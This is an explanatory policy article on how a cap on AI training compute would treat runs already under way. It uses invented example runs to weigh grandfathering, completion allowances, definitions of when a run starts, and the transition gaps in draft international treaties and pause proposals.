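# AI training runs already in progress when a compute cap takes effect

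## Compute caps and the runs they would catch unfinished

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total arithmetic a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training the largest models takes months, so some would probably be partway through training when a cap took effect. Their developers would have started lawfully but planned to use more compute than the cap allows, and legislators would have to decide what those developers may do next.

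The question is timely in late 2026 because developers and lawmakers are debating how to slow the training of the most capable ("frontier") models. On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined US legislation to slow training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Representative Greg Casar replied that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). But no binding cap exists. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, and the deadlines that leading developers accepted at the White House in early December concern auditors and internal controls (Mediafax, *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*).

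### What a training run is

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the parameters' values. A program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its predictions were from the correct ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this step a great many times on a cluster of specialised chips, from the first batch to the finished model.

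Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on "floating-point" numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Each such operation is one FLOP, and the number of FLOP in a run is its training compute. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which it does this work.

There are two ways to estimate the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe both. One starts from the model. Each token of training text (a word or a piece of one) costs about two FLOP per active parameter on the way forward through the model and about four on the way back, when the program works out the corrections, so

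training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Across 23 models for which both methods of estimating compute were possible, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference matters little under a rule that works in powers of ten, but it matters more to a developer whose run ends close to a hard cap, since one method may put the run at 0.85 times the cap and the other at 1.2 times. Erben and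 colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two estimates.

A training run starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across very large datasets and acquires its general abilities. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, but the balance varies widely. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly 1% of its pre-training compute, and cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Under their definition, both phases count towards a model's total, so a developer that used its whole allowance in pre-training would have none left for post-training, which makes the model useful and, in part, safe.

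Throughout the run, the developer saves checkpoints. Each one records the parameters and the state of the training process, so training can resume from it later. Large runs depend on checkpoints because chips fail often. Failures occurred about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips one occurs roughly every half-hour. If ordered to halt training, the developer would still have the last checkpoint, a model that works to some degree but is weaker than the one it had planned.

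### What a cap forbids, and where proposals put it

Laws already use training compute to decide which models face extra requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The provider may still train the model, whereas a compute cap makes it illegal to train above the limit.

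In July, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They call a threshold strict if it prohibits the activity above it and regulated if that activity needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals deal with verification and do not specify a threshold. The other four set strict limits on total training compute that differ by up to a factor of 1,000: 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in that by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Scher and colleagues add a separate strict limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which would affect developers who only want to improve a model they already have.

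In a July 2026 summary, the research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the lowest of the four caps, 50 times the next and half of the highest. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, would already have exceeded the two lowest caps.

The word "known" matters here because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and seventeen months of growth at that rate would multiply its compute by about ten. A leading run that ended in December 2026 would then use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or between 3.6 and 6.3 × 10^27 across the interval. This extrapolates from one large model and may well be off by a factor of two or more, but it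 suggests that even the most permissive cap on the list would now limit the biggest runs.

Some writers use "compute cap" for a limit on how a company divides its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share that goes into making models more capable, for example by cutting it from 66% to 20%. A half-trained model could continue training under such a rule, but more slowly. If its run's chips were cut in the same proportion, to about 30% of the original number, the remaining time would roughly triple. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei mentions limits on computing power as one option but prefers to bar the training and deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching safeguards. Test results could then make a run unlawful at a point nobody could predict. With a ceiling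 on total FLOP, by contrast, the developer can calculate the crossing point before training starts, to within the error of the estimates.

### How often a cap would find a run under way

Training runs typically take two to six months, and usually two to four for state-of-the-art systems, according to Erben and colleagues, who also cite the view that runs longer than a year are unlikely. Run length is limited because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier and is still training. Runs have nevertheless been getting longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in frontier compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's data on 38 frontier language models. This lengthening may end around 2027.

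Given these lengths, Erben and colleagues advise regulators who move a threshold to publish guidance in advance and to avoid "mid-development regulatory surprises", except in an emergency. They were writing about thresholds that trigger duties, and a cap imposed mid-development would be a much larger surprise.

If a developer starts a training run of length T every P days, with T no longer than P, then T of every P days fall inside a run. A cap whose effective date is set without regard to the developer's schedule therefore has a T/P chance of taking effect during a run. For one 150-day run a year, the chance is 150/365, or about 41%. For annual runs of two months it is about 16%, and for annual runs of six months it is 50%. If T is longer than P, the developer always has at least one run under way.

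The chance that a cap catches at least one run in progress rises quickly with the number of developers. If five companies each did one 150-day run a year on independent schedules, there would be a 7% chance (0.59 to the fifth power) that no run was under way on a given date, and a 93% chance that at least one was. These figures are only illustrative. Real schedules are not independent, because new chips reach all developers at about the same time, and a developer may start large runs more or less often than once a year. But a legislator would need luck or a lot of private information to choose a date when no large run was under way.

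All of this describes developers who have not yet reacted to the cap, but start dates can move. UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January for its own reasons. Developers who expect a cap may delay runs they expect it to stop, or hurry runs they hope to save.

### Three invented runs

In this invented example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP takes effect on the cutoff date, the date that decides whether a run counts as begun before the cap. Three developers each have a run in progress, meaning one that began before the cutoff date, is unfinished on that date and is due to end above the cap. Each run has a planned total of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is the compute its developer expects to use from start to finish, including both pre-training and post-training. Each run uses a constant 2 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so a complete run takes 150 days.

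| On the cutoff date | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the start | 120 | 40 | 5 |
| FLOP used | 2.4 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Share of planned total | 80% | 27% | 3.3% |
| FLOP still to come | 6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| Days still to come | 30 | 110 | 145 |
| Total passes the cap | 70 days earlier | 10 days later | 45 days later |

The runs are large but not far beyond current practice. Each uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP a day, or about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s and delivers 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation, so each run needs about 580,000 H100-class chips. (At 20% utilisation it would need twice as many, and at 60% about 390,000.) The first cluster of 100,000 H100s dates from July 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 10 megawatts for every 10,000 such chips, so each hypothetical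 cluster would draw about 580 megawatts.

Each run in the table reaches the cap on its 50th day. Run A passed it long before the cutoff date, when doing so was lawful, and no order can bring its total compute back under the cap. After that date, Run B could train for ten more days and Run C for 45 without exceeding it. If the cutoff date falls at random within a 150-day run like these, there is a two-in-three chance that the run has already passed the cap.

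At this pace, a run uses 10^24 FLOP in just over an hour and 10^25 in 12 hours, so practically every frontier run in progress on the cutoff date would already exceed the caps in the two stricter proposals.

Two of the proposals also set a strict limit on processing speed, 10^19 FLOP/s in Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre. All three invented runs exceed both limits. A developer with permission to exceed the cap on total compute would still need an exemption from the speed limit, or would have to slow down. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the rest of Run A would take 69 days instead of 30.

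Legislators have three broad options. They can require the runs to stop. Run A would then stop on the cutoff date, while Runs B and C could be required to stop either that day or when their total compute reaches 10^27. Legislators can instead exempt every run that began before the cap took effect and let it finish, which lawyers call grandfathering. All three models would then end at three times the cap, the last of them almost five months after the cap took effect. Or legislators can let runs finish within limits, through a completion allowance that might set a final date, a second and higher ceiling, or a minimum amount of compute that the developer must have used by the cutoff date. For example, a minimum of half the planned total would allow Run A to finish but exclude the other two.

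## When a training run has begun, and when it is still the same run

Legislators who want to treat runs in progress differently from new ones must decide when a run starts. They must also decide how much a run can change before it counts as a new one, because developers stop, restart and redirect training many times before they finish a model.

### Five possible starting points

Preparing a large run can take up to a year. Erben and colleagues divide the work into "knowledge points", stages at which the developer can estimate the run's compute use more and more precisely. During infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, the developer has only a rough idea of the model's size and how many chips it can get. It designs the model's architecture 1 to 3 months before training. It does scaling experiments, small trial runs to test the settings, 2 to 6 weeks before training. Between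 two weeks and a few days before the start, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips. It can measure actual use from the first day of training, but it knows the total for certain only at the end.

A developer could point to any of five events along the way as the start of its run.

| Possible start | What it proves | How easily a developer could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a budget | The company intends to train a large model | Very easily: a board can approve several runs in one meeting and cancel them later |
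| Reserving chips | The company has the capacity | Easily, if it needs the chips anyway |
| Registering the run | The company had this plan on this date | Easily, unless registering a run and then dropping it carries a cost |
| Doing small trial runs | The company is preparing something | Very easily: trials go on all the time |
| Taking the first step of the large pre-training run | Training of this model has begun | Cheaply, but only with a working cluster, data and a final design |

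A budget is the weakest evidence that a run has begun, because it is an internal document and doesn't commit the developer to train anything. Reserving chips costs money, but the same chips can serve customers or train another model, and a developer with its own data centres has no need to reserve any. Trial runs involve training, but they usually produce small, separate models that the developer discards, and a large AI company probably has some under way on any given date. If trials counted as the start of a run, nearly every run that a developer had seriously considered would already have begun.

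Registration is better evidence because someone outside the company records the date and the content. It shows what the developer planned, but not that the developer has acted on the plan. Erben and colleagues list what a developer could report once it has committed the chips: the number and type of chips for each phase, their expected utilisation, the method used to estimate compute, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the expected completion date. A developer that had filed all this could not later claim to have planned a larger run.

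The first step of the large pre-training run is the earliest event that changes the model itself. It takes almost no compute or time for a developer that is ready to train. The three invented runs, each with a planned total of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, could each train a model with 5 trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. If each batch held 100 million tokens, the first step would use 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the total, and take 13 seconds. A developer could therefore make a token start, beginning a run mainly so that it counts as in progress.

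### Where existing law puts the start

Regulators have already had to date training runs for other purposes. Under the AI Act, a provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission of any model above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires this notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

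Erben and colleagues argue that a provider knows this when it commits the chips, because by then its estimate is reliable and the main expense has not begun. They place that moment between a few days and four weeks before training, so it would make a poor legal starting point.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, treat notification similarly. Providers plan and allocate compute before the large pre-training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. The notice must give that estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider that made its estimate just before training might not send the notice until 14 days into the run, when one of the invented clusters would already have used 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The date of a notice is therefore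 an unreliable guide to when a run began, but its content is more useful because it gives regulators a record of the planned total for large models intended for the EU market.

For the start itself, the Commission uses the beginning of the large pre-training run. It defines this as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may follow. The Commission needed a starting date because some duties, such as reducing systemic risks, last for a model's whole lifecycle. (The Act's transition dates depend instead on when a model reaches the market.)

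Two American state laws use looser wording. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers that have trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No run has used 10^26 operations on its first day, so "initiated" can widen the laws' coverage only if the developer's plan for the rest of the run counts. The phrase by itself does not settle whether committing the chips is enough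 to initiate training.

These laws place duties on a developer once its run has begun, so developers have a reason to argue for a late start, whereas a completion allowance would give them a reason to argue for an early one. Vague wording may do little harm in SB 53, because a company that reads it narrowly just takes on its duties somewhat later. In an exemption from a cap, the same wording would encourage developers to claim that signing an order for chips had initiated the training.

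### Restarts, rollbacks and larger changes

It is unrealistic to require that a run be uninterrupted. At one chip failure every half-hour, a 150-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 7,200 failures. Restarting wastes little computing capacity, though. Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation from failures at only about 1% for Llama 3.

Developers restart training from checkpoints, which suggests a test of descent, under which a run is the same if training continues from one of its own checkpoints. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, would count as a new run under this test if the new model inherited no parameters. But descent alone is much too generous, because a company that had kept the last checkpoint of a 2024 model could resume training and call it an unfinished run.

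In a rollback, a developer that finds a fault resumes training from an earlier checkpoint, perhaps with different data. The change of data should not end the run, or a developer that removed a corrupted file would lose its right to finish. It is harder to decide whether the abandoned compute should count towards the run's allowance. Suppose that Run B, 40 days old, returns to its checkpoint from day 30 and abandons 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If only the surviving branch counts, the developer may now use another 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^27. The European Commission's counting rules might well favour the developer, since they cover compute that contributes to the model's capabilities and exclude compute that only taught people something. One rollback makes little difference, but a developer could roll back repeatedly, or keep both branches and finish two models from one start. An allowance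 for one run should therefore cover only one finished model.

Developers can also add parameters to a partly trained network. If the 5-trillion-parameter model grew to 10 trillion after half its tokens, the second half would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^27, and the total would rise to 4.5 × 10^27. Limiting the run to its planned total prevents this increase without anyone having to decide whether the larger network is the same model. But the limit would not stop a developer from training a tiny network for an hour before the cutoff date and then enlarging it into the model it wanted. The developer's plan must therefore state the model's size, including any planned growth.

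A merge combines the parameters of two models, for example by averaging them. Under the AI Act guidelines, the merged model's training compute includes that of both. If a cap of 10^27 FLOP used the same method, merging two lawful models of 8 × 10^26 each would produce an unlawful one of 1.6 × 10^27. Merging runs in progress could also add their allowances together. Two of the invented runs, each with a planned total of 3 × 10^27, would then have a joint limit of 6 × 10^27. It would be safer to let the merged model replace both runs and to count their combined compute against the planned total of one.

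Whether reinforcement learning on a base model from before the cutoff date continues the old run or starts a new one depends on when the developer planned it. Suppose a developer finished pre-training at 9 × 10^26 FLOP before that date and now wants to add 3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, which would take the model past the cap. If the developer had always planned this phase, the run was unfinished on the cutoff date, because a run includes post-training. If it had the idea a year later, this is a new run. The parameters are identical in both cases, so only a dated plan can distinguish them. Erben and colleagues point out that large-scale post-training reuses an existing architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. Preparing for it therefore probably leaves fewer records, and the plan may be thinly documented.

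Under continuous training, a developer keeps updating its model with no planned end, so there is no planned compute total to hold it to. At the pace of the invented runs, such training would use 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification when a provider commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. Legislators could adapt this to a cap by requiring a developer to declare a compute total and an end date before the cutoff date. Without that declaration, the checkpoint on the cutoff date would count as the finished model.

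### The one-third rule

Legislators might prefer to measure how much a model has changed. The European Commission's guidelines use compute to measure this when a company modifies someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. It chose a ratio because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

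The rule does not apply to the original developer, although a version in an earlier draft did. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) counted a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the legal threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the most capable models. The final guidelines treat whatever the original provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarizes as "never a new model". According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer With Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), another large pre-training run would still create a new model. This approach suits duties that should follow a model throughout its life, but as an exemption from a cap it would let developers keep adding compute to old models indefinitely,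 as long as they avoided a new large pre-training run.

If legislators applied the one-third ratio to training after the cutoff date, Run A would qualify as the same run, because its remaining 6 × 10^26 FLOP is 25% of the 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP it has already used. The ratio is 275% for Run B and 2,900% for Run C, so both would count as new runs, although nothing about them had changed. A run would pass only if it had used at least three-quarters of its planned total. The ratio therefore measures how far a run has progressed, and legislators who want to favour advanced runs can do so directly by setting a minimum for compute already used.

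Developers could also apply the ratio repeatedly. If each addition stayed just under a third of the total so far, eight additions would multiply a model's compute by almost ten. Some important changes also need very little compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that fine-tuned openly available models and quickly changed their capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Such changes are a stronger objection to the ratio in the AI Act, which uses it to control risk, than to the ratio in a compute cap.

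### A definition based on descent and a filed plan

Descent from a checkpoint and a plan filed in advance can together deal with all these cases:

A run begins with the first update of a model's parameters in its large pre-training run. It remains the same run as long as the same developer continues training from one of its checkpoints towards one finished model. It must also stay within the model size, total compute and end date that the developer filed with an outside body before the cutoff date. The compute used to train any model merged into it counts towards the total.

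The filed total has to be a ceiling on the compute the run uses. For the AI Act, the European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. With that margin, a developer could report 3 × 10^27 FLOP and use 3.9 × 10^27. The extra 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP is nearly as large as the whole cap in the example.

Not every developer will have filed such a plan. EU notices cover only models for the EU market, and they need not include the model's size or an end date. Article 52 also does not separately require developers to report a later increase in the planned total. A legislature elsewhere would have to open a register before the cutoff date, which would warn developers that a cap was coming. Regulators would also need technical proof of when training took place, because a developer controls its own logs.

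Legislators would still have to decide whether abandoned branches count towards the total, and whether a run is still the same run after it changes hands. The Commission suggests that control of the parameters may help to show who is modifying a model. On that basis, a company that bought Run B's checkpoint would be starting a new run, but the answer is less clear if it bought the whole developer and left the same staff to finish the work. A filed plan and 13 seconds of training would satisfy the definition, so legislators would need a further condition if they wanted to exclude purely nominal starts.

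## What draft treaties and existing law say about unfinished runs

No compute cap is in force anywhere, so the closest guidance on how one might treat unfinished runs comes from draft treaties and policy proposals. Two of them set out a complete agreement, article by article, and neither has a completion clause, which would let a run in progress finish above the cap. A third would exempt such runs, but only because of the word "new" in one sentence. The EU's AI Act has a transition rule, but it applies to duties rather than a cap, and developers gained nothing under it by starting to train before the cutoff date.

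### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to prevent "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The coalition's technical body would see the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Smaller runs would need no approval. Post-training would have a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

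The draft also widens the usual meaning of post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The limit for Runs A, B and C therefore depends on whether a half-trained checkpoint counts as an AI created before the agreement entered into force.

There are reasonable arguments both ways. The draft defines AI broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring abilities such as planning or learning, so all three checkpoints would probably qualify. Even Run C, after five days, has used 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, and in an unfinished run that optimisation is still going on. Their notes also suggest they had finished models in mind. They wanted to prevent large modifications to existing models, including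 the 50 to 100 already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, because people can't be stopped from using models whose parameters are public.

For frontier runs, it makes almost no difference whether the checkpoint counts as an existing AI. If it does, each developer may add 10^23 FLOP, which takes about seven minutes at 2 × 10^25 FLOP a day. For Run A, that is less than 0.02% of the remaining work. If it does not, the whole run falls under the limit of 10^24 FLOP. All three runs passed that limit 72 minutes after they began, so they must stop at once. A very generous regulator might ignore all compute used before the agreement took effect, but that would give the developers only another 72 minutes.

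The choice matters more for smaller runs. Suppose a university plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and has used 10^23 when the agreement takes effect. The full run would take about two months on 100 H100 chips, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of 117 days for such a cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the rest of the run is post-training, the remaining 4 × 10^23 FLOP is four times the post-training limit. If it is still pre-training, the total is half the pre-training limit, and the run could continue with approval. But inspectors are supposed to give that approval before training starts, and this run has already started. The draft therefore needs a transition clause even for runs of a size it allows.

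The wording also leaves a possible loophole. The 10^23 limit applies to each post-training run, so a developer could try to finish Run A as 6,000 runs of seven minutes each. Inspectors would have to approve every one and would surely notice the pattern. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, but at this pace they would last at most 43 seconds, and Run A would need 60,000 of them. Chip monitoring would probably expose this too. It would still be simpler to state that all training on the same model after the agreement takes effect counts towards one total.

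### Halting a run and asking to resume

The closest thing to a transition rule is a clause on violations, which requires a country that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the coalition's technical body and halt it. The run may resume only with that body's approval. The clause applies however the country learns of the run, so a regulator could use it on the day the agreement takes effect to stop runs that are already public knowledge.

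Approval to resume could in theory work as a completion allowance, but the clause has no criteria for granting it and no deadline for a decision. It also leaves open whether an approved run may end above 10^24 FLOP or must first be shortened to stay within that limit. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so an American developer could finish Run A only if China did not object, and a Chinese developer would likewise depend on the United States. Each invented run has a planned total of 3,000 times the limit, so neither country seems likely to agree.

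A separate clause allows some runs above 10^24 FLOP. The technical body may make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that its director-general considers safe. A half-finished medical model might well qualify, but a general-purpose frontier model probably would not, because the agreement is meant to prevent such models and starting early would not make one safer.

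A website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries another version of the same treaty, with the same wide definition of post-training (Article II) and the same rule on halting and resuming (Article IV). Two differences might help a developer. First, exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the governing council, so one country in a larger council could not block them alone. Second, a run is approved if the international agency does not respond to a report within 30 days. But that provision applies to reports of planned runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it probably does not cover a request to resume a much larger one. The agency may also extend the 30 days as often as it likes, subject to appeal.

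Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer that continued a run above the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Other countries may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. These provisions make sense against a secret project, but they would apply equally to a company 30 days from finishing a run it had begun lawfully.

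### When the ban would start to bite

No article in Scher and colleagues' draft sets a date for the agreement to enter into force, so there is no cutoff date to plan around. The only grace period is for hardware, and it gives countries 120 days to locate their larger clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. Run A needs another 30 days and Run B another 110, so both could finish within that period if nobody enforced the training ban until the period ended, but Run C would still have 25 days left.

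But the grace period does not apply to training, and monitoring of the largest clusters would begin much earlier. Under an appendix on locating chips, inspectors would be at every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. Each of the hypothetical clusters is about 58 times that size. The chips could stay where they are and keep running existing models for users. The appendix also suggests that governments might compensate people who hand over chips or move them into monitored facilities, but it does not propose compensation for an unfinished model.

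Another appendix describes how countries might reach the agreement in six stages. In the second, the United States and China notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it, and in the fourth, the ban takes effect. None of the stages deals with runs already under way when the ban takes effect. The notices would still give both governments a dated record of large runs before the ban, and they would be more useful if they included each run's planned total compute. Developers would learn during the third stage at the latest that a ban was likely.

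These gaps may not mean much, because Scher and colleagues present the text as an example, leave many details to later annexes and describe their numbers as guesses. An annex could contain a transition rule, though their reasoning suggests it would be strict. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Letting Run A finish would create the kind of model they worry about in the first month of the agreement.

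### A ban that covers possession

The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) include a shorter treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. It is separate from the later proposal by Miotti and colleagues with a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Countries that joined the 2023 treaty would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. They would also need emergency plans for stopping a run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards.

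The ban on possession makes this treaty harsher than the one by Scher and colleagues. If Run A stopped on the day the treaty took effect, its last checkpoint would already have taken 2,400 times the permitted compute to train. Assuming an unfinished model counts as an AI system, the developer could not lawfully keep it. The same is true of Run C's checkpoint, at 100 times the limit, and of finished models such as Llama 3.1 405B, at 38 times. A developer would therefore have no checkpoint from which to resume training if the rules later changed.

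The treaty does give notice, since it enters into force 60 days after a second country ratifies it, or 30 days after ratification for countries that join later. If the second country ratified when the three runs were as far along as in the example, Run A would finish a month before the treaty took effect. Run B would have used 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the effective date and Run C 1.3 × 10^27, and both would have to stop. But the notice would be of little use even to Run A's developer, which would have to give up its finished model after 30 days.

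The treaty's definition of FLOP could undermine these provisions. It counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers can train large models mainly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic. Under a literal reading, most of the operations in such a run would not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A legislature writing a cap would need a similar rule to determine which runs exceed it.

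Scholefield and colleagues also describe proposals that would move the largest runs into an international laboratory. In another paper, Miotti and Wasil suggest a multinational consortium to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Instead of a run being stopped or finished by its developer, the consortium could take over the checkpoint and complete the training itself. The more capable model would still be built, but the developer would lose control of it. A treaty by Tolga Bilge would restrict this option more. His joint laboratory could train above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25, which each of the invented runs reaches in 30 hours.

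### How one word could exempt all three runs

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes one way the United States could introduce a cap of 10^27 FLOP. As a first step, the executive branch would ask companies to "cease and desist from any new AI training runs" that might exceed it. The request would go to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there.

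Runs A, B and C are not new, so under this wording all three could continue to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The last would finish 145 days after the pause began. In the second step, the government would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP within about a year, by which time all three would have finished, so it might never have an official record of the largest models trained during the pause.

Aguirre probably did not intend a general exemption. The single adjective "new" in an illustrative example is weak evidence of a considered policy. It also fits poorly with "cease", which normally refers to something already happening. In addition, a table of safety requirements elsewhere in the essay prohibits both training and deployment of any model above 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifts the cap, with no exception for runs that began earlier.

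Each developer's options would then depend on the order of events. Suppose the pause begins on the cutoff date and the prohibition becomes law 60 days later. Run A has finished by then, but its developer may not deploy the model. Runs B and C are above 10^27 FLOP and must stop. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one inherits the larger one's training compute, so Run A's developer could not avoid the ban by distilling its model into a small one.

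A pause limited to new runs also depends heavily on what counts as new. An official with only Aguirre's sentence to consult, and no filed plan, might well treat the reinforcement learning at the end of Run A as a new run.

Aguirre's proposal also includes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as a limit on processing speed. In Aguirre's own example, the limit applies to inference (the use of a trained model), not to training. The three runs could therefore proceed without the exemption or slowdown that seemed necessary earlier, and Run A could take 30 days instead of 69.

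### Calls to pause and plans to slow down

The best-known call for a pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. As quoted in Nautilus, the letter called for all AI laboratories to "immediately" stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model, and to wait at least six months before resuming.

"Immediately" leaves no time to finish a run, and the sentence refers to training in general, so it naturally includes runs already under way. A developer could object that its half-trained model was not yet more powerful than GPT-4. That objection might have been valid in the first days of a run in 2023, but accepting it would make the pause hard to apply, because the developer would have to keep testing the model to find out when to stop. It is more sensible to judge a run by the system the developer intends to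 build, which would mean pausing all three invented runs.

However, the letter asked only for a temporary pause. If the pause lasted the minimum of six months, Run A's developer could keep its checkpoint and do the last 30 days of training afterwards. The run would use the same total compute as planned but finish seven months after the cutoff date instead of one. Developers need a completion allowance much less when a restriction is temporary and they can keep what they have trained.

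In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed something between a pause and a ban. They suggested stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years by having manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the plan in the Nautilus interview.

Ending production of training chips would not by itself stop Runs A, B and C, because their developers already have all the chips they need. Whether the runs finished would depend on how governments treated existing chips while factories made the new kind. Fithian says that inspectors would have to find and register most of the existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. He also expects the verification tools to take some time to become reliable. If governments relied on those tools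 alone, a run with 30 days left could easily finish before the tools were ready, and one with 145 days left might too. If governments also ordered developers to stop at once, the runs would end without any new technology. Clusters this large are difficult to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is close to the 150 days assumed for the invented runs. A checkpoint would be far less useful after ten years than after six months, since training methods would probably have advanced if research continued.

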